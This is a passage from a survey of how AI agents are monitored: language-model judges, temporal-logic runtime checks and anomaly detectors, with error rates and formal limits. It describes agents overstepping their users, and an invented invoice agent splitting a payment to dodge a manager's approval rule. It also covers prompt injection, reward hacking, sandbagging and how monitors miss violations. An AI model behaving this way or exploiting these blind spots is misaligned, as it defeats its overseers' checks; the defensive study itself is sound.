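# Language-model monitors, formal checks and anomaly detectors for AI systems: what each catches, what each misses, and what combining them adds

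## Three ways to watch an AI system

A monitor is a separate program that observes what an AI system does and raises an alarm or blocks an action. Monitors are needed most for agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, for example to run code or send payments. An agent can do damage within seconds, and it produces more text than its owners have time to read. Most monitors work from all or part of the agent's trace, which is the ordered record of its inputs, outputs and tool calls.

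Most monitors are language models that read the trace. AI monitors are now "the main oversight of internally deployed agents" at the companies that build them, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). Formal checks, which come from software verification, test behaviour against exact rules. Anomaly detectors, which come from statistics, measure how far a case departs from a known pattern. Some developers already combine methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that puts probes in front of a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. Probes are small classifiers that work on the numbers a neural network computes internally.

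### One trace, three monitors

Take an invented wholesaler that gives an agent access to its inbox, its supplier register and its bank account, and tells it to pay the invoices that fall due each week. Company policy requires a manager's approval before anyone pays an invoice above €5,000. One Tuesday the invoice agent produces this trace:

1. It opens an email containing a €12,000 invoice from a packaging supplier.
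2. It finds the supplier's account number in the register.
3. It writes to the manager to request approval.
4. With no reply after an hour, it notes that the invoice is due today and that the supplier accepts instalments.
5. It sends the supplier three payments of €4,000 within four minutes.

A language-model monitor receives this record as text, along with instructions on what to look for, and returns a suspicion score, such as 4 out of 5, with reasons. It can connect the unanswered request in step 3 with the split payment in step 5 even if nobody wrote a rule about split payments. But if it relies on the agent's explanation in step 4, it can return a score of only 2.

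A formal check tests a property, which is an exact statement that a trace either satisfies or violates. If the events in the trace are numbered in order from 1 to n, the approval policy requires that for every event i that pays more than €5,000 towards an invoice v, some event j < i approves v. The trace above satisfies this property because no single payment exceeds €5,000. The check has worked correctly, and the fault lies in the specification, the set of properties the company requires. If the company replaces "pays more than €5,000" with "brings the total paid on v above €5,000", the same trace violates the property at the second payment, whatever the agent wrote in step 4.

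The formal check also needs a labeler, a component that turns raw events into the true-or-false facts the property mentions. Labeling a payment is trivial because the amount is a field in the tool call. Approvals may be harder to label. If the manager answers "fine by me, but check the VAT first", the labeler has to decide whether that counts as approval, and if the labeler is a language model, its mistakes carry over into the formal check.

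Checking a single execution in this way as it runs is called runtime verification. Formal verification is more ambitious, since it proves in advance that every possible behaviour of a model of the system satisfies a property. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, points out that such proofs typically assume a complete and accurate model of the system, which nobody has for a neural network. Runtime verification can instead treat the agent as a black box and check only its outputs.

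An anomaly detector compares the trace with reference data, such as the wholesaler's sessions from the past year. If the agent has almost always paid each supplier once per session, three payments in four minutes will score as highly unusual. But the detector does not account for approval, so it would flag a genuine instalment plan just as readily. And if the agent had split large invoices from its first week, splitting would be part of the normal pattern and the detector would not flag it.

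### Recall, false positives and rare events

Recall is the share of real violations that a monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that turn out to be real violations, and it depends on a quantity outside the monitor: the base rate, or how common violations are in the first place. With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

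precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f).

When violations are very rare, the false positive rate decides whether a monitor is usable. If a software vendor runs invoice agents for many firms and watches one million sessions, of which 100 are bad, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 of the bad sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Staff then face about 10,090 alarms, fewer than one in a hundred of them real. Perfect recall would add ten true alarms and hardly change the workload. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms beside the 90 true ones.

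Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a monitor in daily use. In auto mode, a language-model classifier approves or blocks the riskier actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in place of the user. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time. A quick yes-or-no filter, tuned towards blocking, runs first, and a second stage reasons more slowly about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the filter alone had a false positive rate of 8.5%, and adding the second stage cut it to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the miss rate. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

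These rates are per action, and a session contains many actions. If false alarms were independent, a 0.4% rate would interrupt about a third of harmless 100-call sessions. Anthropic reduces the disruption by letting the agent try another route after a block.

The same trade-off appears in newer models that read whole traces after the event. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two older OpenAI models on logs that human reviewers had already labelled. At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest found nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability). In the vendor's million sessions, that rate would mean about 50,000 false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is,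 but do not look feasible where nearly every instance must be caught.

### Why developers rely on language models

A language-model monitor doesn't need an exact rule, and nobody has one for much of what agents do. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code), and the agent deleted branches on the remote server. The same command would have been fine if the user had asked for it. The difference is the user's intention, and the evidence for that is a sentence in ordinary English. Anthropic tried a version of its classifier that received only the tool calls, without the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but it also blocked things users had plainly requested.

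The deployed classifier fails most often at judging intent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. In the invoice example, the equivalent mistake would be to treat a manager's approval of last month's packaging invoice as approval of this one. Anthropic also withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier, because a persuasive one could lead it to a bad decision. Step 4 of the invoice trace is such an explanation.

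The practical alternative to a language-model monitor is often a tired human reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's actions one by one. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode, which uses a model to review actions, blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic sells the product, and the commands were chosen to be obviously dangerous, but the difference is large enough to explain why developers give this work to a model.

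### Long traces

Agents that work for hours produce long traces, and there is evidence that length impairs a language model's judgement. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied a task similar to the invoice agent's, in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out what the user owes friends and sends the payments. They padded harmless traces from an existing benchmark, SHADE-Arena, with extra email and file searches to fill six length bands, the longest above 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They then inserted a violation at the beginning, middle or end. Some violations sent money to an address one letter off, or to the wrong person for a named role. Others split a prohibited sum into small payments or drew on a budget the user had excluded. Each combination of length and position had 20 traces, and each malicious trace had a harmless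 counterpart that was identical except for the violation.

The monitor scored every trace from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues then calculated the "suspicion gap" by subtracting the mean score of the harmless traces from that of the malicious ones. A useful monitor has a large positive gap. They report that, beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors scored harmless traces higher than malicious ones. In their detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effect was somewhat milder, as the gap narrowed with length and reached roughly zero above 50,000 tokens. Moving the alarm threshold would not help in either case, because harmless traces would cross it about as often as malicious ones.

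Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to give a verdict on any split-payment trace of up to 40,000 tokens and on at least 80% of the longer ones, apparently because it misinterpreted the monitoring question as a request to help with money laundering. A wholesaler using it to watch the invoice agent would have got no score for the trace described above.

The study tested seven Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 generations. The newest date from late 2025 and are about a year old, so the 30,000-token figure may not be a limit for current models. For three of the four violations, the padding changed the mix of tools in the trace as well as its length, so length may not explain the whole effect. For split payments, the mix barely changed but the gap still collapsed, which suggests that length alone does harm.

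Splitting the work between two model calls partly solved the problem. The first call extracted the relevant facts into a short ledger (who received how much, what the user had allowed), and the second scored only the ledger. Above 50,000 tokens, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points for most violations, though the weakest model, Haiku 3.5, gained little. The first call does the job of a labeler, and some of the tests that follow it, such as whether the recipient's address matches the one in the instruction, don't require a language model.

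Longer text has the opposite effect on smaller models, which miss more unsafe passages. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 configurations of guardrail models, which are compact models trained to sort text into safe and unsafe. As the surrounding text grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, recall of unsafe passages fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the models' treatment of safe text hardly changed. When the researchers filled the space with copies of the unsafe passage instead of neutral text, recall fell by only 18 points, so most of the drop came from unsafe content making up a smaller share of the text.

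In contrast to both studies, Anthropic found in its auto mode experiment that the classifier's block rate stayed flat however long the session had run. The human testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's result is compatible with the two studies because the tasks differ. Auto mode's classifier judges one pending action at a time and, in the design Anthropic published, receives a shortened record without tool outputs or the agent's prose. The monitors in *Paranoid Monitors* had to find one bad payment somewhere in the complete trace.

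### Grading severity

Many monitoring systems send a trace to a human only if its score passes a threshold, so the exact score matters. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the British AI safety company Apollo Research, examined how well models assign these scores. Apollo inserted failures into real coding sessions: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions and broader security faults. Sixteen models then used written rubrics to grade 2,904 traces from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). They were six Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.8, six Gemini models from 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, and four OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.4. Most were current when the study appeared in July 2026, but Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra.

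The best models ranked the traces well. Claude Opus 4.8 reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference grades, where 1 means an identical order. The absolute scores were less dependable, as two of Apollo's examples show. In one, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production process that made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In the other, an agent saved a website token to a configuration file after correctly noting that tokens of this type are public by design.

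| Grader | Unrequested production run | Public token saved to file |
|---|---|---|
| Reference grade | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With an alarm threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 raises an alarm for both traces and Opus 4.8 for neither. Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation in the first trace but discounted it because the fix was correct and the system was internal. Apollo found that Claude models often do this, lowering the score for a violation when the work looks local or internal. A company that switches monitor models therefore changes what triggers an alarm, even if it keeps the same rubric and threshold.

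Averaging the scores of models from different providers reduced these errors more than asking one model repeatedly, but it cannot remove errors that the models share. The study would have difficulty revealing shared errors because its reference grades also come from a pipeline of language models. The pipeline was given information about the inserted failure, and Apollo's staff adjusted it until it matched their own view in 99 of 100 hand-reviewed cases. If every model misjudged some type of trace in the same way, the reference grades could contain the same mistake, which would then count as correct.

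### Errors of reading and missing evidence

A monitor can fail because it handles its evidence badly or because the evidence is not there. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) separates the two with an upper bound on the balanced accuracy of any monitor that examines a single trace. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases passed. The bound is ½ + ½·TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the probability distribution of traces when the system behaves and the distribution when it violates the property. TV runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no trace could come from both).

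Xu's test case is an assistant that tells a customer a stored detail, such as a delivery address, and sometimes gives out another customer's data. At TV = 1 the leak is obvious, such as a blood type in place of an address. A 20-line program that checks whether the value belongs to the right field scored 100%. Nine language models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9%. Much of that shortfall came from a missing instruction. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was of the right kind raised the average of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. Xu had written that rule into the program from the start.

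At TV = 0, the leaked value is an ordinary address that could just as well be the customer's own. The bound is then 50%, and without further evidence an exact rule has to guess, just as a language model does. When Xu reran the request with the other customer's data changed and told the models to compare the two answers, their average rose to 90%.

A program that adds up the invoice agent's payments is as accurate on a trace of 50,000 tokens as on one of 500, and it does not make the mistakes that language models make with rules about order and time. But fixed rules can still do worse on longer traces. In *StepShield* (2026), a detector built on fixed rules scored 0.34 for early detection of misbehaviour in traces of 3 to 8 steps and 0.18 in traces of 15 to 20. A language-model judge fell from 0.71 to 0.47, a smaller relative loss. Anyone assessing a particular system therefore needs to know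 which of the language model's weaknesses a non-linguistic check removes and which it shares.

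## A temporal-logic monitor compared with language-model judges

Many company rules concern the order of events. For example, a manager must approve an invoice before anyone pays it, and every invoice must eventually be paid. To check such a rule, a language model has to connect events that may be hundreds of steps apart, while a formal monitor only has to store what the rule still requires. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) tested both approaches on the same logs. Their system, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), uses a labeler to turn each step into true-or-false facts, then checks the sequence of facts against rules written in linear temporal logic. The language-model judges received the log and the rules in English and had to find the violations.

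### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how facts may change over a sequence of steps. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Its formulas combine facts, such as *pay* and *approve*, with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "implies" (→) and four operators about time:

- ○A ("next"): A holds at the next step.
- ◇A ("eventually"): A holds now or at some later step.
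- □A ("always"): A holds now and at every later step.
- A U B ("until"): B holds now or at some later step, and A holds at every step before that.

In temporal logic, "Every invoice is eventually paid" becomes □(invoice → ◇paid). "No payment before approval" becomes ¬pay U approve, which means no payment occurs until the step when approval arrives. Read strictly, this formula also requires approval to arrive at some point. A company that allows an invoice to go unapproved and unpaid would write (¬pay U approve) ∨ □¬pay instead.

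LTL defines truth over infinite sequences, but a monitor can check only the steps taken so far. TRAC therefore returns one of three verdicts. A rule is violated if no continuation of the trace could satisfy it, satisfied if no continuation could break it, and undecided otherwise.

### Progression on a five-step trace

TRAC finds its verdict by a technique called formula progression. After each step, it rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the trace must satisfy. A plain fact becomes true if the labeler reports it at that step and false if not. For "until", the rewriting rule is

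progress(A U B) = progress(B) ∨ (progress(A) ∧ (A U B)).

Either B is true now and nothing more is required, or A is true now and the same requirement applies at the next step.

The wholesaler's invoice agent produced a trace of five steps. Suppose that every payment now needs approval, whatever its size:

| Step | Event | Facts reported | Remaining formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the invoice email | none | ¬pay U approve | undecided |
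| 2 | Finds the account number | none | ¬pay U approve | undecided |
| 3 | Asks the manager for approval | none | ¬pay U approve | undecided |
| 4 | Notes that the invoice is due | none | ¬pay U approve | undecided |
| 5 | Pays the supplier | pay | false | violated |

At steps 1 to 4, *approve* is false and ¬pay is true, so the rewriting gives false ∨ (true ∧ (¬pay U approve)), which simplifies to the original formula. At step 5, *approve* is still false and ¬pay is now false too, so the expression becomes false. If the manager had approved the invoice at step 4, the formula would have become true then, and the payment at step 5 would have been allowed.

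The monitor does the same small amount of work at step 5,000 as at step 5, and a person can read the remaining formula. TRAC also records each step at which a formula changed, as evidence for its verdict. The more common technique compiles the rules into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states. With progression, a developer can add a rule without rebuilding anything if the labeler already reports the facts the rule uses.

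Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are always correct if the labeler is perfect, meaning that it reports every relevant fact and never a false one. However, TRAC may not reach a verdict as early as possible. For example, a company might mistakenly require both that a payment eventually happens and that no payment ever happens. No trace can satisfy this, but progression leaves the formula unchanged for as long as nobody pays, so TRAC reports "undecided". Such cases are rare in real specifications.

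Software bugs could still undermine the proof, but some evidence suggests that the logical part is easy to get right. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares a purpose-built monitor with MonPoly, an established program for checking temporal rules. On 18 traces of simulated medical evacuation missions, both flagged the same six moments and no others, and each check took microseconds.

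The basic algorithm's verdict on a rule is final, so it cannot report a second violation of that rule by a long-running agent. A variant called TRAC with Reset restarts each rule after a verdict, and the researchers used it for their audits. But restarting can change what a rule means. If the manager approves the invoice at step 4, the rule is satisfied and restarts, so the payment at step 5 counts as a payment without approval. To avoid this false alarm, the labeler has to treat approval as a state that is still true at step 5, not as an event at step 4.

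### The labeler

In TRAC's main experiments the labeler was a language model, so the formal check again depended on a model's reading.

One wrong label can disable the rule for the rest of a run. If the labeler labels the request for approval in step 3 as an approval, the formula becomes true and the basic algorithm reports "satisfied" whatever the agent pays later. If a labeler makes this mistake in 2% of steps, independently, it will have disabled the rule in about a third of runs by step 20 (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Missing a real approval produces a false alarm instead.

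The researchers measured labeling accuracy for six models, from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three test environments, accuracy was 98% or 99%, except that the Qwen model reached only 87% in one of them. In the third, a delivery-planning problem, all six models scored between 77% and 79%. The largest models did no better than the smallest, which suggests a shared cause. It may be that facts such as "this area of the truck is free" depend on earlier actions, while the labeling prompt asks about the current one. If so, a stronger model would not help much, but a short program that tracks the truck's contents would.

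### Audits of agent logs

The three environments were text-based simulations in which language-model agents worked under rules they had been told to follow:

- In Trucks, taken from a planning competition, agents delivered 20 packages under 27 rules, such as "package2 should be delivered before package1 is delivered".
- In TextWorld, agents cooked a meal under four rules. One was that an agent which takes an item must examine it in the next step.
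- In ScienceWorld, agents used a thermometer under five rules. One required them to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

The agents sometimes broke the rules anyway, so the auditors had violations to detect. Some judges received only the log and the rules. Others also received one to three examples of compliance and violation for each rule. A third group received the examples and a list of the facts that were true at each step, which they were told to trust completely. TRAC used labels from the same kinds of model.

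The researchers scored each method by F1 over 40 runs. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

TRAC with a language-model labeler had the highest F1 in all three environments. Even small models used as labelers matched or exceeded the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the correct facts did not reliably improve their scores, so misread events cannot explain all of their errors. The judges also had trouble applying the rules to a known sequence of events.

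The design favours TRAC, however, because the reference answers came from TRAC with Reset, run with perfect labels. TRAC with a language-model labeler could therefore lose points only for wrong labels. Any mistake in the LTL version of a rule would affect both TRAC's answer and the reference answer, so a judge that read the English rule correctly would be marked wrong. For Trucks, software generated the formulas from the competition's formal rules, but for TextWorld and ScienceWorld the researchers translated the rules by hand, which can introduce errors.

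Scoring by step makes the task harder. One TextWorld rule forbids taking the knife unless the agent uses it to cut something within the next four steps, and auditors had to report a violation only at the fourth step. A judge that noticed the unused knife but reported it when the agent picked it up would be marked wrong, though a human supervisor might find that report just as useful.

Another difference is that the labeler considered one action at a time, while the judge had to process a whole log and write a line for every action, covering up to 27 rules at once. Some of TRAC's advantage may therefore come from giving the model smaller tasks, which also helped Yang and colleagues' two-call monitor without any formal logic. Testing judges that check one rule at a time, with a running list of the relevant facts, would help separate the effect of smaller tasks from that of formal logic.

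### Synthetic traces

A second set of experiments avoids the problem of TRAC supplying its own reference answers. The researchers generated traces of random observations, such as "a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", in which every fact is obvious from the text. Half of the traces satisfied a given rule, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The simple rule was ◇(A ∧ ○◇B), meaning that A occurs at some point and B occurs at a later step. The complex rule was a tree of 16 permitted sequences, all ending in the same event. The judges only had to answer "valid" or "invalid" for each whole trace.

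In the first test, the gap between the relevant events grew from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple rule, smaller models began to lose accuracy at a gap of about 10 and eventually did little better than guessing, while the strongest models remained accurate. On the complex rule, the strongest models lost accuracy too. The traces also grew longer with the gap, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from the distance between events and how much from the amount of text.

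In the second test, the trace length stayed fixed and the judge had to check 1 to 20 rules at once. In the third, each step contained more objects, so the judge had to find the relevant one among distractors. The results were much the same in both tests. Smaller models struggled even with simple rules, and the strongest models struggled once the rules were complex. The wording of the rules did not seem to be the cause. The researchers tried informal English, precise English, and precise English with the LTL formula attached, and none was reliably better across models and rules.

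TRAC was not part of these experiments because, with correct labels, it would make no mistakes. The experiments show where a language model becomes unreliable when it reads a log without tools, but a company could build a better judge. A judge with a code interpreter could write a few lines that search the log for A and then for B, which amounts to writing a formal check. Alamdari and colleagues list monitors written by language models as future work.

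The seven models that the study lists, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also old, dating from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The best of them already handled the simple rule across 1,000 steps, so newer models can probably handle more complicated rules before their accuracy falls. The results are better evidence of what makes temporal rules difficult for a language model than of what today's models can handle. For a rule that someone can state exactly, TRAC also has practical advantages that do not depend on how good the judge is. It always returns the same verdict for the same labels, and checking another thousand steps takes very little computation beyond the labeling.

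### What a monitor can decide from a finite trace

No monitor can check certain rules, however good its labels are. In formal verification, where "safety" has a narrower meaning than in "AI safety", a safety property states that something bad never happens. Any trace that violates a safety property does so at a particular step, and nothing later can undo the violation. For example, the invoice trace violates "No payment before approval" at step 5, and a later approval does not change that.

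A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. "Every invoice is eventually paid" is the standard kind of example. When an invoice arrives, progression turns □(invoice → ◇paid) into

◇paid ∧ □(invoice → ◇paid).

The first half records that a payment is outstanding. When the payment arrives, this half disappears and the original formula returns. The rule can never become false, because an unpaid invoice might still be paid later, and it can never become true, because another invoice might arrive. TRAC will therefore report "undecided" after every step. The remaining formula shows whether a payment is outstanding, but it can't trigger an alarm.

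Adding a deadline solves this. "Every invoice is paid within 30 steps" is a safety property, because the thirtieth step without payment is a violation. In LTL, the deadline is written as a chain of "next" operators, meaning the invoice is paid now, or at the next step, or at the one after that, up to 30. Because the deadline counts steps rather than days, an agent that takes 30 steps in a minute could break the rule within a minute. A deadline in calendar time requires timestamps and a logic that can use them.

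Plain LTL can't add up numbers either. To check the invoice agent's €5,000 limit on the total paid, LTL can use a fact called *over_limit*, but something else, usually the labeler, must calculate the total. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes the same distinction. The logic can express a rule that an alarm must sound within k steps, but not a limit on the false positive rate over a rolling window, because it can't compute a rate. Richer logics have the necessary arithmetic.

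### From detecting violations to preventing them

A monitor that can block actions is more useful than one that only reports them, but it can enforce only some policies. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it before it breaks a policy. Such a monitor decides using only what the program has done so far in the current run. It cannot wait for a later step to repair a problem, because the program might stop before then. Any rejection must also come after a finite number of steps. Schneider proves that any policy enforceable in this way is a safety property.

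One of his examples is a seller who has received a customer's payment. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it cannot guarantee that the customer receives the service, because the seller can do nothing. Similarly, a monitor can block an unapproved payment by the invoice agent, but it cannot get an invoice paid by halting the agent.

Even some safety properties cannot be enforced by halting the program. One example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can see from the clock when the rule is broken, but stopping the program does not stop the clock. If the limit is a number of program steps, stopping the program does work, because no further steps occur. A 30-day deadline for paying an invoice depends on the clock. A monitor can report that the deadline has passed, but halting the agent on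 day 29, before it has paid, would guarantee a violation. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) generalises the analysis by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those, like the passing of time, that it can only observe.

This framework cannot check information flow. Whether an agent's messages let an outsider infer a customer's secret depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and a single trace does not show that. This is why the models in Xu's study needed a second run to recognise a leaked address that looked ordinary.

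A monitor can also try to steer an agent before it breaks a rule. An extended version of TRAC samples possible continuations of the agent's work over the next three steps and estimates the risk from the share that break a rule. If the risk is too high, the monitor can choose the most compliant of five sampled actions, insert a reminder of the rule, or take the next action from a copy of the model that has been told only to follow the rules. In tests with 40 runs for each method, for every combination of model and environment, at least one of these interventions reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance, though no single intervention worked best everywhere. Because the forecast relies on samples, it can't guarantee that any particular run will follow the rules.

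### Checking tool calls directly

Two other systems reduce the labeler's role by using rules about tool calls, which already have a fixed structure. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a form of temporal logic whose facts are a tool's name, arguments and result. One example rule requires every search to be followed eventually by a citation. Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the trace and checks whether any rule would be definitively broken. It checks "eventually" rules only after the run ends, because until then a later call could still satisfy them.

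Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial workflows, with 360 runs per model in each of three settings. Compliance was a weighted score from 0 to 1. In the first setting, the monitor scored finished runs without intervening. In the second, it blocked a violating call with a warning but allowed the call if the agent repeated it exactly. This raised compliance for five of the seven models. In the third, the monitor ended the run after repeated violations of one rule, and three models scored lower than they had with no enforcement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.60 with no enforcement, 0.87 with warnings and 0.53 with forced termination. Ending a run prevents the agent from completing steps that other rules require, so strict enforcement of one rule can cause violations of others.

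The runs also show that a correct answer is weak evidence that the model followed the correct procedure. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls.

In a separate experiment on questions about software repositories, Elkoussy and Perez compared an exact rule with a language-model judge. The rule required every name, file path and number in an answer to have appeared in the output of some tool. The judge decided whether the trace supported every factual claim. The two methods gave the same verdict on 78% of traces, but mostly because both rejected the great majority of answers. Agreement beyond chance was close to zero (a Cohen's kappa of 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). The rule accepted 21% of answers and the judge 6%, partly because a refusal such as "I could not find it" contains nothing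 for the rule to check and so passes automatically. The rule worked as written, but it was a poor match for what its designers meant by a supported answer.

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, also consults the databases behind the tools. Its rules have forms such as "Before" and "After". Under one rule, a shop's customer service agent can retrieve an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C checks the last condition against the shop's records. When the agent proposes a tool call, Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logical constraints. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all be true at once, then checks them. If the call breaks a rule, the agent has to generate another one.

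The shop also allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions stated the policy. With Agent-C in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a human. The check compares payment methods using database records, so the customer could not change its result through persuasion.

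On retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised conformance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The design should produce a perfect score, since no call runs unless the solver accepts it, but the score doesn't cover harmful actions for which nobody wrote a rule. More surprisingly, the agents also completed more tasks, with the rate rising from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The later conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports lower completion rates, but still gains of about three points for both models.

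Schneider's limit still applies to Agent-C's "After" rules, such as one requiring the agent to close every file it has opened. If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C can end the session with an error, but it cannot guarantee that the agent closes the file.

### Facts from trusted code

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a framework that specifies where the monitors' facts come from. The application's own code checks approvals and classifies the contents of reports, and a statement by the model that something has been approved does not count as evidence. AgenticRV can pass the resulting facts to different kinds of monitors, such as a temporal-logic engine and an ordinary program, and combine their verdicts before a tool call goes ahead.

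Ferrando also gives an exact condition for when a monitor has enough information to check a rule. The rule must give the same answer for any two traces that look the same to the monitor. In one test that failed this condition, an agent received approval to report on incident A and then sent a report on incident B. The monitor blocked the report when the trace included the incident numbers. When Ferrando removed them, the trace looked identical to that of a properly approved report, so the monitor let it through, and no improvement to its logic could have corrected this.

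The main test used an agent that responds to computer incidents. A temporal monitor required a recent approval and a recent backup before any repair, and prohibited reports that the application had classified as secret. A second monitor checked the text of each report for a secret key and its destination against a list of permitted addresses. Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences containing 28 safe requests and six unsafe ones. Two unsafe requests went ahead when either monitor ran alone, and none did when both ran together. The monitors blocked no safe requests, whether alone or combined.

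Ferrando constructed the sequences to exercise both monitors, so the counts don't show how often real agents would get past them. In one of the temporal monitor's two misses, the application's code had wrongly labeled a secret report as harmless, and the monitor accepted the label. The other monitor caught the report because it read the text itself. Using trusted code instead of a language model to assign labels protects the labeling from persuasion, but not from programming errors.

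Many agent logs also lack the facts that temporal rules need. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of temporal rules on recorded runs from two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. The records largely lacked approvals, timestamps and changes of state. Without them, the temporal rules could only sort actions into risky and harmless types, and a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. A company that wants to enforce "no payment before approval" must therefore first record each approval as a separate event, with the invoice number attached, instead of leaving it in the text of an email.

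## Eight fixed rules tested on eight models

People wrote most of the rules in the previous section from policies. A developer can also derive rules from recorded attacks by prohibiting sequences of tool calls that recur in them. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (Zhang, 2026) examines how well such rules work when the model behind the agent changes.

### The experiment

Zhang used the simulated banking and office environments of *AgentDojo* (2024), in which agents make payments and manage emails, calendars and files. The benchmark combines ordinary user tasks with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text the agent reads. For example, a bank statement that the agent has been asked to summarise might contain an instruction to send money to a stranger.

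From 847 adversarial traces of one model, GPT-4o mini, Zhang mined eight temporal-logic rules. Each rule prohibits one pattern, consisting of a trigger and a harmful completion within the next five steps, such as an account lookup followed by a transfer. Two of the eight rules flagged more than 5% of harmless tasks, so Zhang switched them off. Zhang then ran the same attacks against eight models and recorded how many the monitor caught:

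| Model | Entropy of attack patterns (bits) | Calculated ceiling on recall | Observed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.19 | 98% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 97% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.31 | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 93% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 84% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 79% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.64 | 31% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.81 | 27% | 6% |

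Entropy measures how varied the attack patterns are. It is 0 bits if every attack follows the same pattern, and log₂ m bits if attacks are spread evenly over m patterns. In general,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of pattern i.

Recall falls as entropy rises, with a correlation of −0.87 across the eight models. The two Gemini models have far higher entropy than the rest, but the correlation is even stronger without them, at −0.96. Zhang found no significant relationship between recall and the models' general capability ratings, although eight models are too few to rule one out. Most of these models are a year or more old, so the explanation for the pattern matters more than the ranking.

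### The bound

Zhang's explanation is a mathematical ceiling on recall. Suppose that every attack follows exactly one pattern and every rule detects exactly one pattern. Recall is then the sum of the probabilities of the patterns that the rules cover. A monitor with n rules covers at most n patterns, so the best it can do is cover the n most common ones:

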